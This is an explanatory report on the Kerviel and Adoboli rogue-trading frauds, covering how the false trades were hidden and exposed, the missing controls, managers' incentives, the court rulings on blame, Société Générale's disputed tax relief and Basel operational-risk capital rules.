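The assistant may have entered the false trades without knowing they were false, since recording what the trader told him was part of his job. The email is harder to explain innocently, because the inspectors concluded that nobody could have calculated the figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. They left the question of collusion to the courts. They found no evidence that Kerviel's managers or other colleagues knew about the hidden positions.

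Collusion can defeat several checks at once. Suppose an assistant and a reconciliation team each miss one false trade in ten. If they work independently, both will miss only one in 100. If the assistant helps the trader, the reconciliation team is the only remaining check, and one in ten gets through. Even more will get through if the team asks the assistant for explanations. In July 2007 the middle office asked Kerviel's assistant about a difference in Kerviel's accounts. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged.

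A bank can reduce this risk by requiring evidence from outside the trading desk and its assistants. Rotating assistants between traders would also help, because a new assistant would have to join the deception or question it. But rotation is difficult when assistants need detailed knowledge of complicated products.

### How a capital calculation exposed Kerviel

At the end of 2007 Kerviel had no open index position, but he still had a gain of almost EUR 1.5 billion to hide. He concealed it with eight false forwards on share indices and named ClickOptions as the counterparty. The interim findings put the forwards' face value at about EUR 40 billion. The forwards did not appear in the daily report on counterparty risk because the bank assigned no such risk to ClickOptions, its own subsidiary.

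On 2 January 2008 Kerviel asked staff to replace ClickOptions as the counterparty with a small outside broker, perhaps to avoid the year-end reconciliation between group companies. He supplied a forged document to support the change. The change made the bank appear to have a huge exposure to a firm that might fail.

Risk staff saw the exposure on 7 January but suspected a mistake because it was so large. The next day, Kerviel told a colleague in front-office support that the trades represented money he owed the broker. She later admitted she had not understood his explanation. He cancelled the forwards on the evening of 9 January, and the assistant entered the EUR 1.5 billion provision the next morning to keep the gain hidden. The alert disappeared from the daily report, and the risk staff closed the matter.

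The back office had sent a copy of Kerviel's eight forward trades to the finance department on 8 January, before he cancelled them. Finance staff needed it to calculate the Cooke ratio, an international measure of whether a bank has enough capital for its risks. The cancellation did not change that copy, so the forwards were still in the calculation when staff saw the first results on 15 January. The trades had added about EUR 3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted exposure.

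This was partly because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker. Staff also asked whether they could net the trades against each other. A bank might have a gain of EUR 100 million on one contract with a firm and a loss of EUR 95 million on another. If the firm fails, the bank can lose only EUR 5 million if a valid agreement lets it combine the two contracts, but without one it could lose EUR 100 million and still owe the EUR 95 million.

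Finance staff asked Kerviel how he had replaced the cancelled trades, but he gave no clear answer. The middle office assured them that it had received confirmations, but these were forged. At a meeting on 17 January, after learning that the missing agreement was the problem, Kerviel claimed that the real counterparty was a different bank. That claim reduced the figure to about EUR 390 million, but finance staff still asked him for a signed contract.

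On 18 January the finance department warned managers in the equity derivatives division, who were surprised by the size of the trades and the use of a broker. Kerviel sent another forged email and re-entered the forwards, six of them in the name of the new bank. That evening a manager offered to call someone he knew there. The call on Saturday showed that the trades were fictitious. By Sunday the bank had found the real position of EUR 49 billion, which it closed between Monday and Wednesday.

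The capital calculation therefore exposed false trades that hid an old gain, not the position that was about to cost the bank billions. A call to the broker on 8 January would probably have uncovered the fraud 11 days earlier. Kerviel built the position over 13 trading days, so if he bought at a steady pace, he had bought less than EUR 20 billion of futures by 8 January.

### The checks that were missing

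The inspectors identified five checks the bank lacked that would probably have exposed the fraud. The bank started introducing them after January 2008, and PwC reviewed its progress. The last column gives each check's status in the equities division at the end of April, or the bank's target date for completion.

| Missing check | What it could have shown | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled and changed trades | Repeated cancellations shortly before a check was due | In place |
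| Trades with distant start dates | Large trades that nobody had confirmed | In place |
| Gross positions | Real and false trades that cancelled out | Delayed by technical problems |
| Technical counterparties | Hundreds of futures with no named counterparty | Early 2009 |
| Provisions during the month | Adjustments hundreds of times the normal size | Spring 2009 |

Mustier admitted to Sawyer that the bank had not designed its net limits to detect fraud. The bank added gross checks for Kerviel's type of business. It also began daily reconciliation with internal counterparties, which would have let false ClickOptions trades go undetected for only a day instead of up to a month.

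Cancelled trades are harder to monitor. Mustier said the equity derivatives business made a few hundred thousand trades a day, and staff could cancel thousands of them for ordinary reasons, such as adding a client's details. The bank therefore decided to use filters to pick out suspicious patterns. Mustier warned that with too many alerts "you would not check anything thoroughly". PwC found this problem in the new check on distant start dates, which flagged many routine trades.

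A small random sample could supplement the filters. Kerviel's roughly 1,000 false entries, most of them probably from 2007, amount to about four per trading day. Suppose the bank cancels 5,000 trades a day and staff check a random 1% of them, or 50. The chance of picking at least one of his in n trading days is:

P = 1 − 0.99⁴ⁿ

This comes to about 57% after one month (21 trading days) and 92% after three months. The sample would work only if staff called the supposed counterparty, because Kerviel had an answer ready whenever they asked him.

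The bank had some warning that its controls were weak. Finextra reported that France's banking commission had recommended stronger security for its operations after inspections in 2006 and 2007. According to PwC, the bank's own inspectors had identified some of the weaknesses that Kerviel exploited, but the bank was slow to correct them. The Mail & Guardian reported that Kerviel accused the bank of negligence for failing to detect his false trades. French courts later had to decide how much of the blame the bank shared.

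## UBS, 2011: failure after a review of rogue-trading controls

In July 2008, six months after Jérôme Kerviel's losses came to light at Société Générale, UBS reviewed how much it could lose to unauthorised trading. Its operational risk staff concluded that no bank could prevent such trading entirely, but found no weakness that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period. Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the exchange-traded funds desk in London, used false entries to exploit such a weakness from December 2008 until September 2011, when UBS found that he had lost $2.3 billion.

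### The reviews of 2008 and 2010

The first review drew on guidance the FSA had issued after the Kerviel fraud, and it found some weaknesses. UBS told the regulator how it would fix them, and the regulator was satisfied. In December 2010 the risk staff completed a second review to see whether the fixes had worked.

| Weakness found in July 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | What happened in 2011 |
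|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | A new computer system, the Supervisory Control Portal, now sent supervisors alerts | The report on fund trades went to a former supervisor, and the one on futures did not work until 26 August |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | Reporting had improved, partly because of the portal | The desk's new supervisor did not receive the reports on cancelled, amended and late trades |
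| Control staff were not ready enough to challenge traders | Communication and training had dealt with this | Staff repeatedly accepted Adoboli's explanations |
| The funds business was complex and might need its own review | No review needed, because a recent internal audit had covered the desk | The whole loss arose on that desk |

The second review seems to have relied too much on the measures UBS had introduced without checking enough whether they worked. In October 2011, UBS (2011) admitted that two sets of controls had been ineffective on 31 December 2010, the month of the review. Staff were not confirming equities trades that settled more than 15 days ahead, as they were supposed to, and the check on cancelling or changing these trades had also stopped working properly. The reconciliation of trades between the bank's own desks did not work either, and Adoboli exploited the gaps in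 both sets of controls.

Internal auditors had found related problems in June 2010. Supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed, and the compliance department did not monitor how supervisors used the portal's alerts. The auditors rated these problems as medium risk, so the board's risk and audit committees did not hear about them. The rating also let the auditors close an issue once they had evidence of a fix, without testing the fix, and they closed all of the issues.

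The auditors could easily have run a direct test by entering a dummy trade with a settlement date 30 days away, cancelling it, and waiting to see whether anyone asked about it.

### How Adoboli hid his positions

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is an investment fund whose shares trade on an exchange. Adoboli's desk dealt in shares and futures and could also trade for the bank's own profit. UBS (2011) said in September 2011 that the $2.3 billion loss came from bets on American and European share indices over the previous three months. The futures were real, so he used three methods to create the false records he needed to make the desk's net position look small.

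The first was a one-sided internal trade. When one desk sells 1,000 futures to another desk in the same bank, the seller should record −1,000 and the buyer +1,000. UBS's front-office risk system let a trader enter just "internal" as the other party and did not create the matching entry. Adoboli could therefore cancel out a real purchase of 1,000 contracts with an internal sale, although no other desk had bought anything. A bank can detect this by adding up the internal trades of all its desks:

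Sum of internal purchases − sum of internal sales = 0

In this example the result would be −1,000.

Adoboli also delayed entering real trades in the front-office risk system while they appeared in the futures settlement system. In the earlier example of 1,000 index futures, a trader who waited until the next day to book the purchase would keep the EUR 1 million loss out of the first day's report. A trader who books profitable trades at once and losing ones late can make almost any day look good, but the two systems will disagree until he enters the late trades.

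The false ETF trades, which appeared to hedge the futures, were the most important. Adoboli gave some of them distant settlement dates, so no shares or cash were due for weeks. He could also give them false prices, because the system had no automatic filter for unrealistic prices or unusually large trades.

UBS had a procedure that should have caught the deferred trades. According to Press Trust of India's *Indian outsourcing unit blamed for $2.3 billion loss by UBS trader* (2012), the back office identified them from the "T+14 report", a list kept by an outsourcing provider in India. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), found that an important control report had not appeared for several months and that nobody had noticed. If this was the T+14 report, its absence would explain why staff did not chase the missing confirmations. Staff who receive a report only when something is wrong may assume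 that all is well when none arrives, so a bank should also send one on days with nothing to list.

The false hedges were very effective at hiding risk. According to the judge at his trial, Adoboli at one stage exposed UBS to possible losses of $11.8 billion (Keith, 2012, *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*). Shirbon reported for Reuters on evidence that the false trades made the risk on one day appear to be only $2.3 million.

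### The "Umbrella"

Adoboli kept a reserve of undeclared profits that he called the Umbrella. Suppose a desk earns $10 million on Monday and loses $5 million on Tuesday. If the trader declares only $4 million on Monday, he can use the other $6 million to report a profit of $1 million on Tuesday. A manager then sees two small gains and has no reason to ask about a large gain followed by a loss.

John Hughes, the desk's most senior trader, learned of the Umbrella in a chat message on 20 January 2011. He later said he had felt "a bit sick", but within three weeks he supported it. He suggested how to divide the day's profits between the Umbrella and the official accounts, and in April he asked for some of the money to cover a loss of his own. Hughes usually reported the desk's daily result, which he admitted meant "lying every day". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), as the FSA had been renamed,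 banned him from the industry in 2014.

The daily profit report therefore passed through two traders who knew it was false. Hughes could have exposed the scheme eight months before it ended, but he thought he would lose his job if UBS found out.

### The warnings of 2011

The table follows the main warnings, mostly as the FSA describes them.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
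| January–June | Desk revenue of $21 million in the first quarter and $52 million in the second, after $9 million in all of 2010 | Line managers and product control | Did not ask how the desk had earned it |
| 23 June–15 July | Four breaches of the desk's risk limits | Front-office managers | Congratulated the desk once, received one request for permission, and took no specific action on the other two |
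| Mid-July to August | An internal futures trade with no other side | A junior employee in operations | Accepted Adoboli's explanation and cleared the break without telling product control |
| 8 August | Breaks caused by late booking of futures | Line managers | Told operations that Adoboli would book the trades that day |
| 11 August | A CHF 209 million break still open at the deadline for July's month-end checks | Product control, then senior managers on 19 August | Asked for an explanation and decided on 24 August that no money was at risk |
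| 19 August | More one-sided internal futures | The desk's supervisor | Told Adoboli in writing that the practice was unacceptable, but did not investigate properly |
| During August | Requests to suspend $1.6 billion of profit and loss | A junior product controller | Did not challenge them adequately or tell superiors |

The desk's revenue deserved questions even without any sign of fraud. The desk earned $73 million in six months, about eight times its revenue for the whole previous year. Managers expected some increase because the desk had joined a new division in April and received higher limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits. The $52 million earned in the second quarter works out at roughly $800,000 per trading day. To earn that from market movements alone, the desk would have had to average 0.8% a day on a position of $100 million, its full daytime limit. Client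 business could have contributed, but nobody worked out how much.

One of the limit breaches was obvious from the profit. According to FINMA, Adoboli told his manager that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million. Within the $100 million limit, he would have needed a 6% market move to earn that much. In FINMA's account, the manager congratulated him first and only later reminded him to ask permission. The FSA adds that the manager made the need for permission clear and told his own supervisor. Nobody disciplined the desk for any of the four breaches.

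The suspensions were the clearest warning in the accounts. They are meant for booking errors and late prices, but Adoboli used them to remove losses. FINMA found that in August he persuaded product control that a $1 billion loss in the trading systems was a booking error he would soon fix. The suspensions he requested that month totalled about 22 times the desk's revenue for the first half of the year. Even if they had all been for honest mistakes, a desk making errors of that size should not have kept trading.

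William Steward, an accountant in product control, started asking questions in August after receiving a report of a $3.57 billion discrepancy. Adoboli blamed a demanding client, staff shortages and a shortcut he had taken instead of booking every trade. "It wasn't very impressive, but it made sense," Steward later told the court, according to Bloomberg.

### Reports sent to the wrong supervisor

Until April 2011, Adoboli's supervisor sat near the desk in London. UBS then moved the desk into its Global Synthetic Equities division, under a manager in New York. It planned to transfer the supporting staff and systems in stages and had not finished when the losses came to light.

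The portal kept sending reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades to the former supervisor. FINMA found that he acknowledged the warnings even though he was no longer responsible for the desk. His acknowledgements made the control appear to work, which may have kept others from noticing the mistake. When the report on futures started working on 26 August, UBS sent it only to the traders on the desk, including the one whose unauthorised trading it should have exposed.

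These mistakes cannot fully explain the failure, because the new supervisor had enough information to investigate. He knew about the limit breaches, and staff told him about the breaks on 8 and 19 August. But he was on another continent and relied on what Adoboli told him.

UBS could have reduced the risk by keeping the former supervisor responsible for the desk until the new one had signed for every report, limit and open break. The two managers might have disliked sharing the work for a few weeks, but one person would always have been clearly in charge.

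### Operations staff who helped traders clear breaks

UBS's operations division was the desk's main check outside the front office, but its staff saw their job as helping traders. They worked with the desk to clear breaks quickly and rarely questioned the explanations they received. Some middle-office staff also hoped to become traders, and this might have made them less willing to challenge the front office, according to the independent investigation for the regulators.

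Operations staff have good reason to help traders, who usually know best how to correct an honest mistake. This becomes a problem when managers judge the staff by speed. Suppose a team handles 1,000 breaks a month, of which five hide unauthorised trades. A team that believes every explanation will be right 99.5% of the time and clear its list faster than one that checks. The bank's reports on operations mostly measured efficiency, so they would not have shown whether staff were checking the explanations.

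Adoboli's desk also produced so many breaks that junior staff came to expect them, when the desk's poor record should have led to closer checks. From June 2011 the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion, according to FINMA.

Some back-office staff reported problems. Rory Boulton, whose team supported the desk, emailed his bosses about a booking problem. According to Fox Business' *UBS "rogue trader" colleague knew but covered back*, Adoboli's lawyer suggested at the trial that Boulton had known about the false trades and was protecting himself, which Boulton denied.

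The FSA criticised staff for failing to pass concerns upwards, but the CHF 209 million break did reach senior managers and a risk committee, who accepted that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it on 31 August, and the next day operations confirmed that the positions were flat. A rule could have made escalation automatic, for example by sending every break above $100 million to a senior finance manager whatever the trader said about it. But escalation would have helped more if the committee had refused to close the break without evidence from someone other than Adoboli. UBS's interim chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, conceded in a memo quoted by Finextra that the bank's systems had detected unexplained activity but staff had not investigated it sufficiently.

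### The question Adoboli could not answer

Steward kept finding gaps in Adoboli's records. On 14 September 2011 he asked Adoboli to name the other parties to the ETF trades, and Adoboli could not, according to The Independent. Steward warned him by phone that the bank had a "problem" if those parties did not pay, The Local reported. Adoboli then confessed by email.

UBS staff could have asked for the counterparty's name much earlier, because their own reconciliation in July had already shown an internal trade with no counterparty. The fraud at Société Générale also ended when managers contacted a supposed counterparty.

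### The penalties and the trial

The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million in November 2012. It started with £42.4 million, which was 15% of the division's revenue over the previous 12 months, and took off 30% because UBS settled early. The Independent's *Rogue trader Kweku Adoboli sentenced to prison loses appeal bid* puts the loss at £1.4 billion, so the fine was about 2% of the loss. UBS also withheld or took back more than £34 million in pay from employees, according to the FSA.

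FINMA capped the risk-weighted assets of UBS's investment bank, banned it from making acquisitions, and required approval for new activities that would make its operations more complex. It also criticised UBS for giving Adoboli pay rises and bonuses even though he had repeatedly broken the rules. FINMA's most useful step may have been to order an outside audit of whether the new controls worked, since the second review had reached mistaken conclusions.

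The bank's chief executive, Oswald Grübel, resigned and took responsibility. UBS absorbed the loss and still made a net profit of CHF 1,018 million that quarter, according to its *Third Quarter 2011 Report* (2011).

At his trial Adoboli admitted exceeding his limits and booking false trades, but argued that he was trying to make profits for UBS and acting in line with its culture, according to Fox Business' *Ex-UBS rogue trader Adoboli tries again for appeal*. The jury had to decide whether he had abused his position and whether he knew that honest people would consider his conduct dishonest. On 20 November 2012 it convicted him of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting.

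Although Adoboli admitted the false entries, the judge suspected that the jury acquitted him on those counts because it was not sure he had made them mainly for his own financial gain. The judge accepted that Adoboli had at first tried to maximise the bank's profits, with his bonus and career a secondary aim, and had then taken larger and larger positions to win back his losses.

One conviction covered an earlier period in which the trading had caused no provable loss. Keith gave him four years for that and seven for the later period, to be served concurrently. In 2014 the Court of Appeal refused him permission to challenge the convictions and called the case against him "in truth overwhelming". The FCA banned him from the financial services industry.

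## Managers who tolerate profits, and the dispute over blame

Kweku Adoboli's manager at UBS and the options desk's supervisor at National Australia Bank (NAB) both knew that their traders were breaking limits. They already knew enough to object, so a better report would not have helped. After each large loss, investigators and courts have had to decide how much of the blame such managers deserve.

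### Why managers leave profitable traders alone

Krawiec (2000) argued in *Accounting for Greed* that managers tolerate some rule-breaking because they gain from it. Traders typically received a bonus of 10% to 12% of their net profits, and a trader who earns more also raises the pay and standing of his superiors. At Kidder Peabody, Joseph Jett's false profits helped his supervisor earn $15.4 million for 1993.

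Krawiec adds that star traders get less scrutiny. This lets them take larger risks, which may produce the profits that keep scrutiny low. A trader's reputation can also reduce scrutiny from outside the bank. Nick Leeson had advised the Singapore exchange on its settlement procedures, and Krawiec suggests that its officials may have missed the danger of his positions partly because they thought so highly of him.

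Star traders can also leave. After large trading losses in 1994, Salomon Brothers began paying some staff up to half their earnings in its own shares, which they could not sell for five years. The bank lost 20 of its 200 managing directors, including several top traders, and later dropped the plan.

A manager's interests can differ from the bank's. Suppose a desk reports a profit of $50 million a year, of which the manager receives 1%, and there is a 2% chance that the profit is false. If the manager demands proof, he will find any fraud early and keep his job, but there is a 10% chance that an honest trader resigns and the desk loses a year's profit. If he does not demand proof and the profit is false, the bank eventually loses $2 billion and he loses a job worth $2 million to him.

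| Manager's choice | Expected cost to the manager | Expected cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Demand proof | $49,000 | $4.9 million |
| Do not ask | $40,000 | $40 million |

The manager does slightly better by not asking, although not asking costs the bank eight times as much as asking. But if he thinks the chance of fraud is 3% instead of 2%, he does better by demanding proof. Self-interest therefore explains why a manager doesn't question a trader he has no reason to doubt, but not why he ignores a series of serious warnings, unless he doesn't recognise them as warnings.

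Some managers did not know enough to recognise suspicious profits. Jérôme Kerviel's last manager at Société Générale had no trading background, and neither did the man who first investigated Joseph Jett at Kidder Peabody. Asking a basic question can also embarrass a manager who is supposed to be in charge, and it earns him little credit. If the profit is real, he has annoyed a good trader, and if he stops a fraud early, nobody sees the loss he prevented.

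Krawiec distinguishes breaches of risk limits from hidden losses. A manager may share the gains when a trader takes too much risk and wins, but he has much less to gain from a loss the trader is hiding from him. Krawiec attributes the manager's failure to see hidden losses partly to escalation of commitment. In experiments, people who had chosen to hire an employee later rated that employee's work more highly and gave larger rewards than people who had not made the choice.

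Her conclusion that managers have made "a conscious decision" to tolerate some evasion goes further than her evidence. She calls her ideas very preliminary and wants researchers to test them, and she relies on well-known scandals, which don't show how managers treat successful traders who are honest. Some of her better evidence covers a whole market. After a Salomon trader submitted false bids for government bonds, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission said that false statements and records were "nearly universal" among the firms it investigated. This suggests that the firms shared habits, but not necessarily that managers decided to tolerate them.

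Kerviel fits the theory badly. His bonus for 2006 was only EUR 60,000, and he hid the gain of about EUR 1.5 billion that would have made him a star trader. His managers failed to supervise him properly even though they had little to gain from it.

### Knowing, suspecting and failing to ask

People who claim that "the bank knew" can mean several things. A manager knows about unauthorised trading if he has seen the positions or someone has told him about them. He suspects it if he has noticed something that honest trading does not easily explain. He fails to ask if it is his job to check and he does not, in which case he may suspect nothing.

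In one of Krawiec's examples, the Japanese oil company Showa Shell lost $1.06 billion through unauthorised currency trading by its finance department. Two of the trader's superiors had known about the trades but had not reported them, and both resigned.

Robert Citron, the elected treasurer of Orange County, California, lost $1.5 billion of public money on risky investments. State law required him to report monthly to the county's board of supervisors, but the board never asked for the reports. County auditors checked his department once in the four years before the county went bankrupt. Citron had delivered high returns for years, which let the county avoid raising taxes or cutting services.

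Suspicion is harder to prove, because a manager may keep it to himself and avoid learning more. Lawyers call this avoidance wilful blindness and may treat it much like knowledge.

What the manager knew also matters. The NAB supervisor knew that the options desk was over its limits, but that does not mean he knew about its false trades. Likewise, letting a trader exceed a limit of EUR 125 million does not amount to accepting a position of EUR 49 billion.

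### The argument over the "rogue trader" label

Defenders of the "rogue trader" label argue that a determined trader can defeat reasonable controls with lies and forgery. Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016), which sets out the bank's position, accepts that some of its controls were weak but blames their failure on Kerviel's deliberate fraud. According to the bank, Kerviel told investigators that it had not known about his positions, and later changed his defence. The positions eventually exceeded the bank's entire capital, and the bank argues that nobody would knowingly have allowed that. The bank also says it dismissed some of his line managers for failing to carry out checks, not for knowing what he was doing.

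The size of the positions is a good reason to doubt that his managers knew about all of them. His lies are weaker evidence, because they show only that he expected someone at the bank to object. A trader might lie to the back office about a position his own manager would have tolerated.

Critics object that the label "rogue trader" turns the failures of many people into the misconduct of one. Georges Gamma, who helped UBS investigate Adoboli's trading, thinks the way a bank works matters as much as the trader's personality, according to finews.asia's *What Makes a Rogue Trader?* Some critics add that banks and governments have their own reasons to prefer a single culprit.

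Blame depends largely on how hard the trader was to catch. Three of Kerviel's seven forged emails had no visible flaw, and it would be unfair to blame a colleague for believing one of those. But exposing him didn't require anyone to spot a forgery, since an ordinary check by phone with the supposed counterparty was enough in the end.

### Rulings on Barings, Daiwa and UBS

The British and Singapore inquiries into Barings both blamed its managers, but the Singapore inspectors were less willing to believe what the managers said. Lord Eatwell, speaking for the Labour opposition, summarised the British findings in the House of Lords in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The inquiry had named three causes: Leeson's concealed trading, a total failure of management, and a serious regulatory failure by the Bank of England. Eatwell said all three were necessary for the collapse. He complained that the Chancellor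 of the Exchequer had originally blamed only a rogue trader, when the report also revealed "a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system". The Bank of England had not visited Barings for three years.

Eatwell had a political reason to spread the blame, since he wanted a change of government as well as a review of banking supervision. But his point about causes is sound. If a loss would not have happened without both a dishonest trader and careless managers, proving the trader's guilt does not clear the managers.

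The trade-press report *Barings Report Attacks 'Institutional Incompetence'* found a sharp contrast between the Singapore findings and earlier ones. Krawiec quotes the central passage, in which the inspectors respond to Barings' claim that it did not know account 88888 existed, or that the S$1.7 billion it sent to Singapore was paying for that account's positions. They replied that this claim, if true, strongly suggested that key managers were "grossly negligent, or wilfully blind and reckless to the truth". On this reasoning, ignorance was no defence for the managers, because it would itself suggest negligence or wilful blindness.

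The inspectors' argument does not prove that anyone in London knew about Leeson's unauthorised trading. The group treasurer, who blamed the odd requests for cash on poor bookkeeping, seems to have misread a warning rather than decided to let him continue.

Eatwell also asked whether the people who had run Barings should ever be allowed to run a bank again. In the later disqualification case against three of its directors, the judge counted among their failures letting Leeson control both trading and settlement, which a director can do without knowing about any hidden loss.

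Daiwa's senior managers were responsible, at most, for weak checks until Toshihide Iguchi confessed, after which they knew about the loss and delayed reporting it. The Osaka court that ruled against some of the directors found both kinds of fault at the bank, though neither makes Iguchi less guilty. The inspectors had failed to ask Bankers Trust about the account, and the branch manager forged records after the confession, knowing what he was hiding.

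The UBS decisions also covered different parties. The jury convicted Adoboli of fraud, and the FCA later banned him because his offences showed "a clear and serious lack of honesty and integrity". UBS was fined for its own weak controls, and John Hughes, a colleague who had known about the hidden profits, was banned in 2014. Adoboli's defence that he had followed the bank's culture did not conflict with these decisions. The jury could have believed that UBS encouraged traders to take risks and still have convicted him, because it had to decide whether he had been dishonest, not whether the bank was well run.

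### Kerviel's conviction and the damages he owed

French courts considered Kerviel's guilt and the bank's responsibility separately over eight years. Société Générale (2026), a filing dated 31 July, sets out most of the decisions, and the bank's 2016 statement describes the labour court's ruling.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2010 | Criminal court, Paris | Convicted Kerviel |
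| 24 October 2012 | Court of Appeal, Paris | Upheld the conviction, with five years in prison (two suspended) and damages of EUR 4.9 billion |
| 19 March 2014 | Court of Cassation | Upheld the conviction but overturned the damages |
| 7 June 2016 | Labour court, Paris | Ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him about EUR 450,000 |
| 23 September 2016 | Court of Appeal, Versailles | Held him partly responsible for the loss and set damages at EUR 1 million |
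| 20 September 2018 | Committee of the criminal review court | Refused to reopen the conviction |

The criminal courts found Kerviel guilty of breach of trust, forgery, using forged documents and fraudulently entering data into a computer system. These convictions establish that he deceived the bank, but not whether all of his managers did their jobs.

The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, made the lower award possible in 2014. It abandoned a rule that had entitled victims of property crimes to full compensation, however careless they had been, and allowed judges to take the victim's own fault into account. At the Versailles hearing in June 2016, a prosecutor argued that the bank "had left the door open" and deserved no damages, according to Reuters.

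The Versailles court found that the loss could not have happened without the bank's "woefully inadequate oversight systems", according to the ruling quoted in Business Recorder. It accepted that the net loss was EUR 4.9 billion but ordered Kerviel to pay EUR 1 million, about 0.02% of that. This percentage does not measure his share of the blame. Société Générale called the sum realistic given what he could afford, and it had already said that no individual could pay the full amount.

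The labour court came closest to finding that the bank had known what Kerviel was doing. French employers must begin disciplinary action within a fixed time of learning about misconduct. The judges decided that the bank had started too late, because it had noticed Kerviel exceeding his trading limits before January 2008. Société Générale replied that those breaches were tiny compared with the hidden positions and said it would appeal, so the ruling may not have been final.

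Kerviel asked for a review of his conviction in May 2015, after a police commander who had led the original inquiry claimed that the bank had used her. The committee that considered his request found no new fact to justify reopening the case.

### The disputed tax relief

Société Générale also had a financial reason to present itself as the victim of a fraud it could not have prevented. The loss entitled it to tax relief of about EUR 2.2 billion, more than 2,000 times what Kerviel eventually had to pay. Under French tax law, a company can lose this relief if its managers' failures made the fraud possible.

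In *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair*, the journalist Martine Orange reported for the news site Mediapart that a working paper written for prosecutors in May 2008 had already pointed this out. The paper's author, Cédric Bourgeois, noted that the bank seemed particularly interested in showing that the fraud was complex. He also thought it "barely plausible" that Kerviel's direct superior had not known, given the number of alerts in 2007. Kerviel's superiors denied knowing, and the bank's own inspectors found no evidence that they did. The bank said it had never heard of the paper and that the criminal investigation had not dealt with tax.

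Part of Bourgeois's case rests on doubtful figures. He says that Kerviel bought more than a million Euro Stoxx contracts and 150,000 DAX contracts on 19 October 2007, and that the bank had to pay EUR 2 billion in margin calls. At the price of the DAX futures that Eurex queried the following month, the DAX contracts alone would have been worth about EUR 30 billion, as much as the whole position the inspectors found for the end of October, when Kerviel was betting on a fall.

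The tax dispute is about how serious managers' failures must be for a company to lose tax relief. Critics cite an October 2007 ruling in which the Council of State, the highest administrative court, refused relief to the telecoms company Alcatel CIT because of its own failings. They add that the French banking regulator fined Société Générale EUR 4 million in July 2008 for weak controls. The bank relies on a 2011 opinion from the Council, which it interprets to mean that a company loses the relief only if senior executives deliberately decided not to set up controls. In an answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government described the case law on "manifest" failures by managers as limited so far to one particular case.

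If the bank is right, careless managers keep the relief even if their oversight was "woefully inadequate", and only those who chose to have no controls lose it. In the legal journal article *Affaire Kerviel*, Dufour (2016) warned that the matter was less simple than the media suggested.

After the Versailles ruling, the finance minister ordered a new review of the tax relief. In January 2018, Dow Jones Newswires relayed a report that the authorities were trying to recover the money (*France Seek to Claw Back EUR2.2 Billion SocGen Tax Benefit*). According to the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament later cited press reports that Paris prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation into how officials came to grant the relief.

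The dispute was still open in July 2026. The tax authorities had told Société Générale that they intended to challenge the deduction of the EUR 4.9 billion. According to the bank's filing, this has no immediate effect, because the authorities can confirm the challenge only when the bank is ready to use its remaining tax losses from the affair to offset profits. The bank does not expect to reach that point for several years and has set nothing aside for the possible cost. The filing is hard to reconcile with Orange's account, in which the state had already refunded EUR 1.69 billion in March 2008 and another EUR 500 million a year later.

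## What regulators changed: capital, control rules and personal liability

Courts and inquiries dealt with individual losses, but regulators also changed the rules for banks that had not lost anything. In 2004 they agreed to require banks to hold capital against operational risk. After the Kerviel fraud they published lists of the controls they expected banks to have, and from 2016 British regulators made named managers answerable for their areas.

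### Capital for operational risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Basel II, the international agreement of 2004, was the first to require a separate amount of capital for operational risk, which includes unauthorised trading. Banks could calculate this amount in three ways, the simplest of which set it at 15% of gross income. Another multiplied the gross income of each business line by a separate factor, because the Basel Committee treated income as a rough guide to the scale of a business and so to its likely losses. Large banks could use their own statistical models, which had to estimate a loss the bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years.

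No bank has suffered enough large trading frauds to estimate that figure from its own history. The models relied heavily on other banks' losses and on judgement, so similar banks could reach very different answers. Basel III replaced all three methods with one formula, set out in the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*:

Capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

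BIC, the business indicator component, is the base charge. It depends on the business indicator, a measure of the bank's size that combines its interest, fees, trading results and other income and expenses, averaged over three years. According to the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the charge is 12% of the first EUR 1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between EUR 1 billion and EUR 30 billion, and 18% of the rest. A bank with an indicator of EUR 10 billion therefore has a base charge of:

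(1 × 0.12) + (9 × 0.15) = EUR 1.47 billion

ILM, the internal loss multiplier, adjusts the charge to reflect the bank's own loss record. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years, after subtracting any money it recovers. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. The table shows the multiplier for this bank with three different loss records. In the last row, the bank has a single loss of EUR 4.9 billion, the size of Société Générale's, and no other losses in the ten years.

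| Average annual loss | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | EUR 0.80 billion |
| EUR 98 million | EUR 1.47 billion | 1.00 | EUR 1.47 billion |
| EUR 490 million | EUR 7.35 billion | 1.68 | EUR 2.46 billion |

The EUR 4.9 billion loss would triple the requirement for a bank with no previous losses, but that adds only about EUR 1.7 billion of capital. If each euro of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more than borrowed money, the increase would cost roughly EUR 170 million a year until the loss drops out of the ten-year average. The loss itself already gives the bank's owners a much stronger reason to prevent another fraud than this extra cost does.

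In many places the multiplier has no effect, because the Basel standard lets national supervisors set it at 1 for every bank. It is already 1 for banks with an indicator of up to EUR 1 billion unless the supervisor decides otherwise. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of banks that share data on operational losses, records that Canada includes loss history and Australia leaves it out. The European Union also leaves it out, and Britain has chosen to do the same when its rules take effect, which is planned for January 2027. A French bank that repeated Société Générale's loss today would therefore still have a multiplier of 1.

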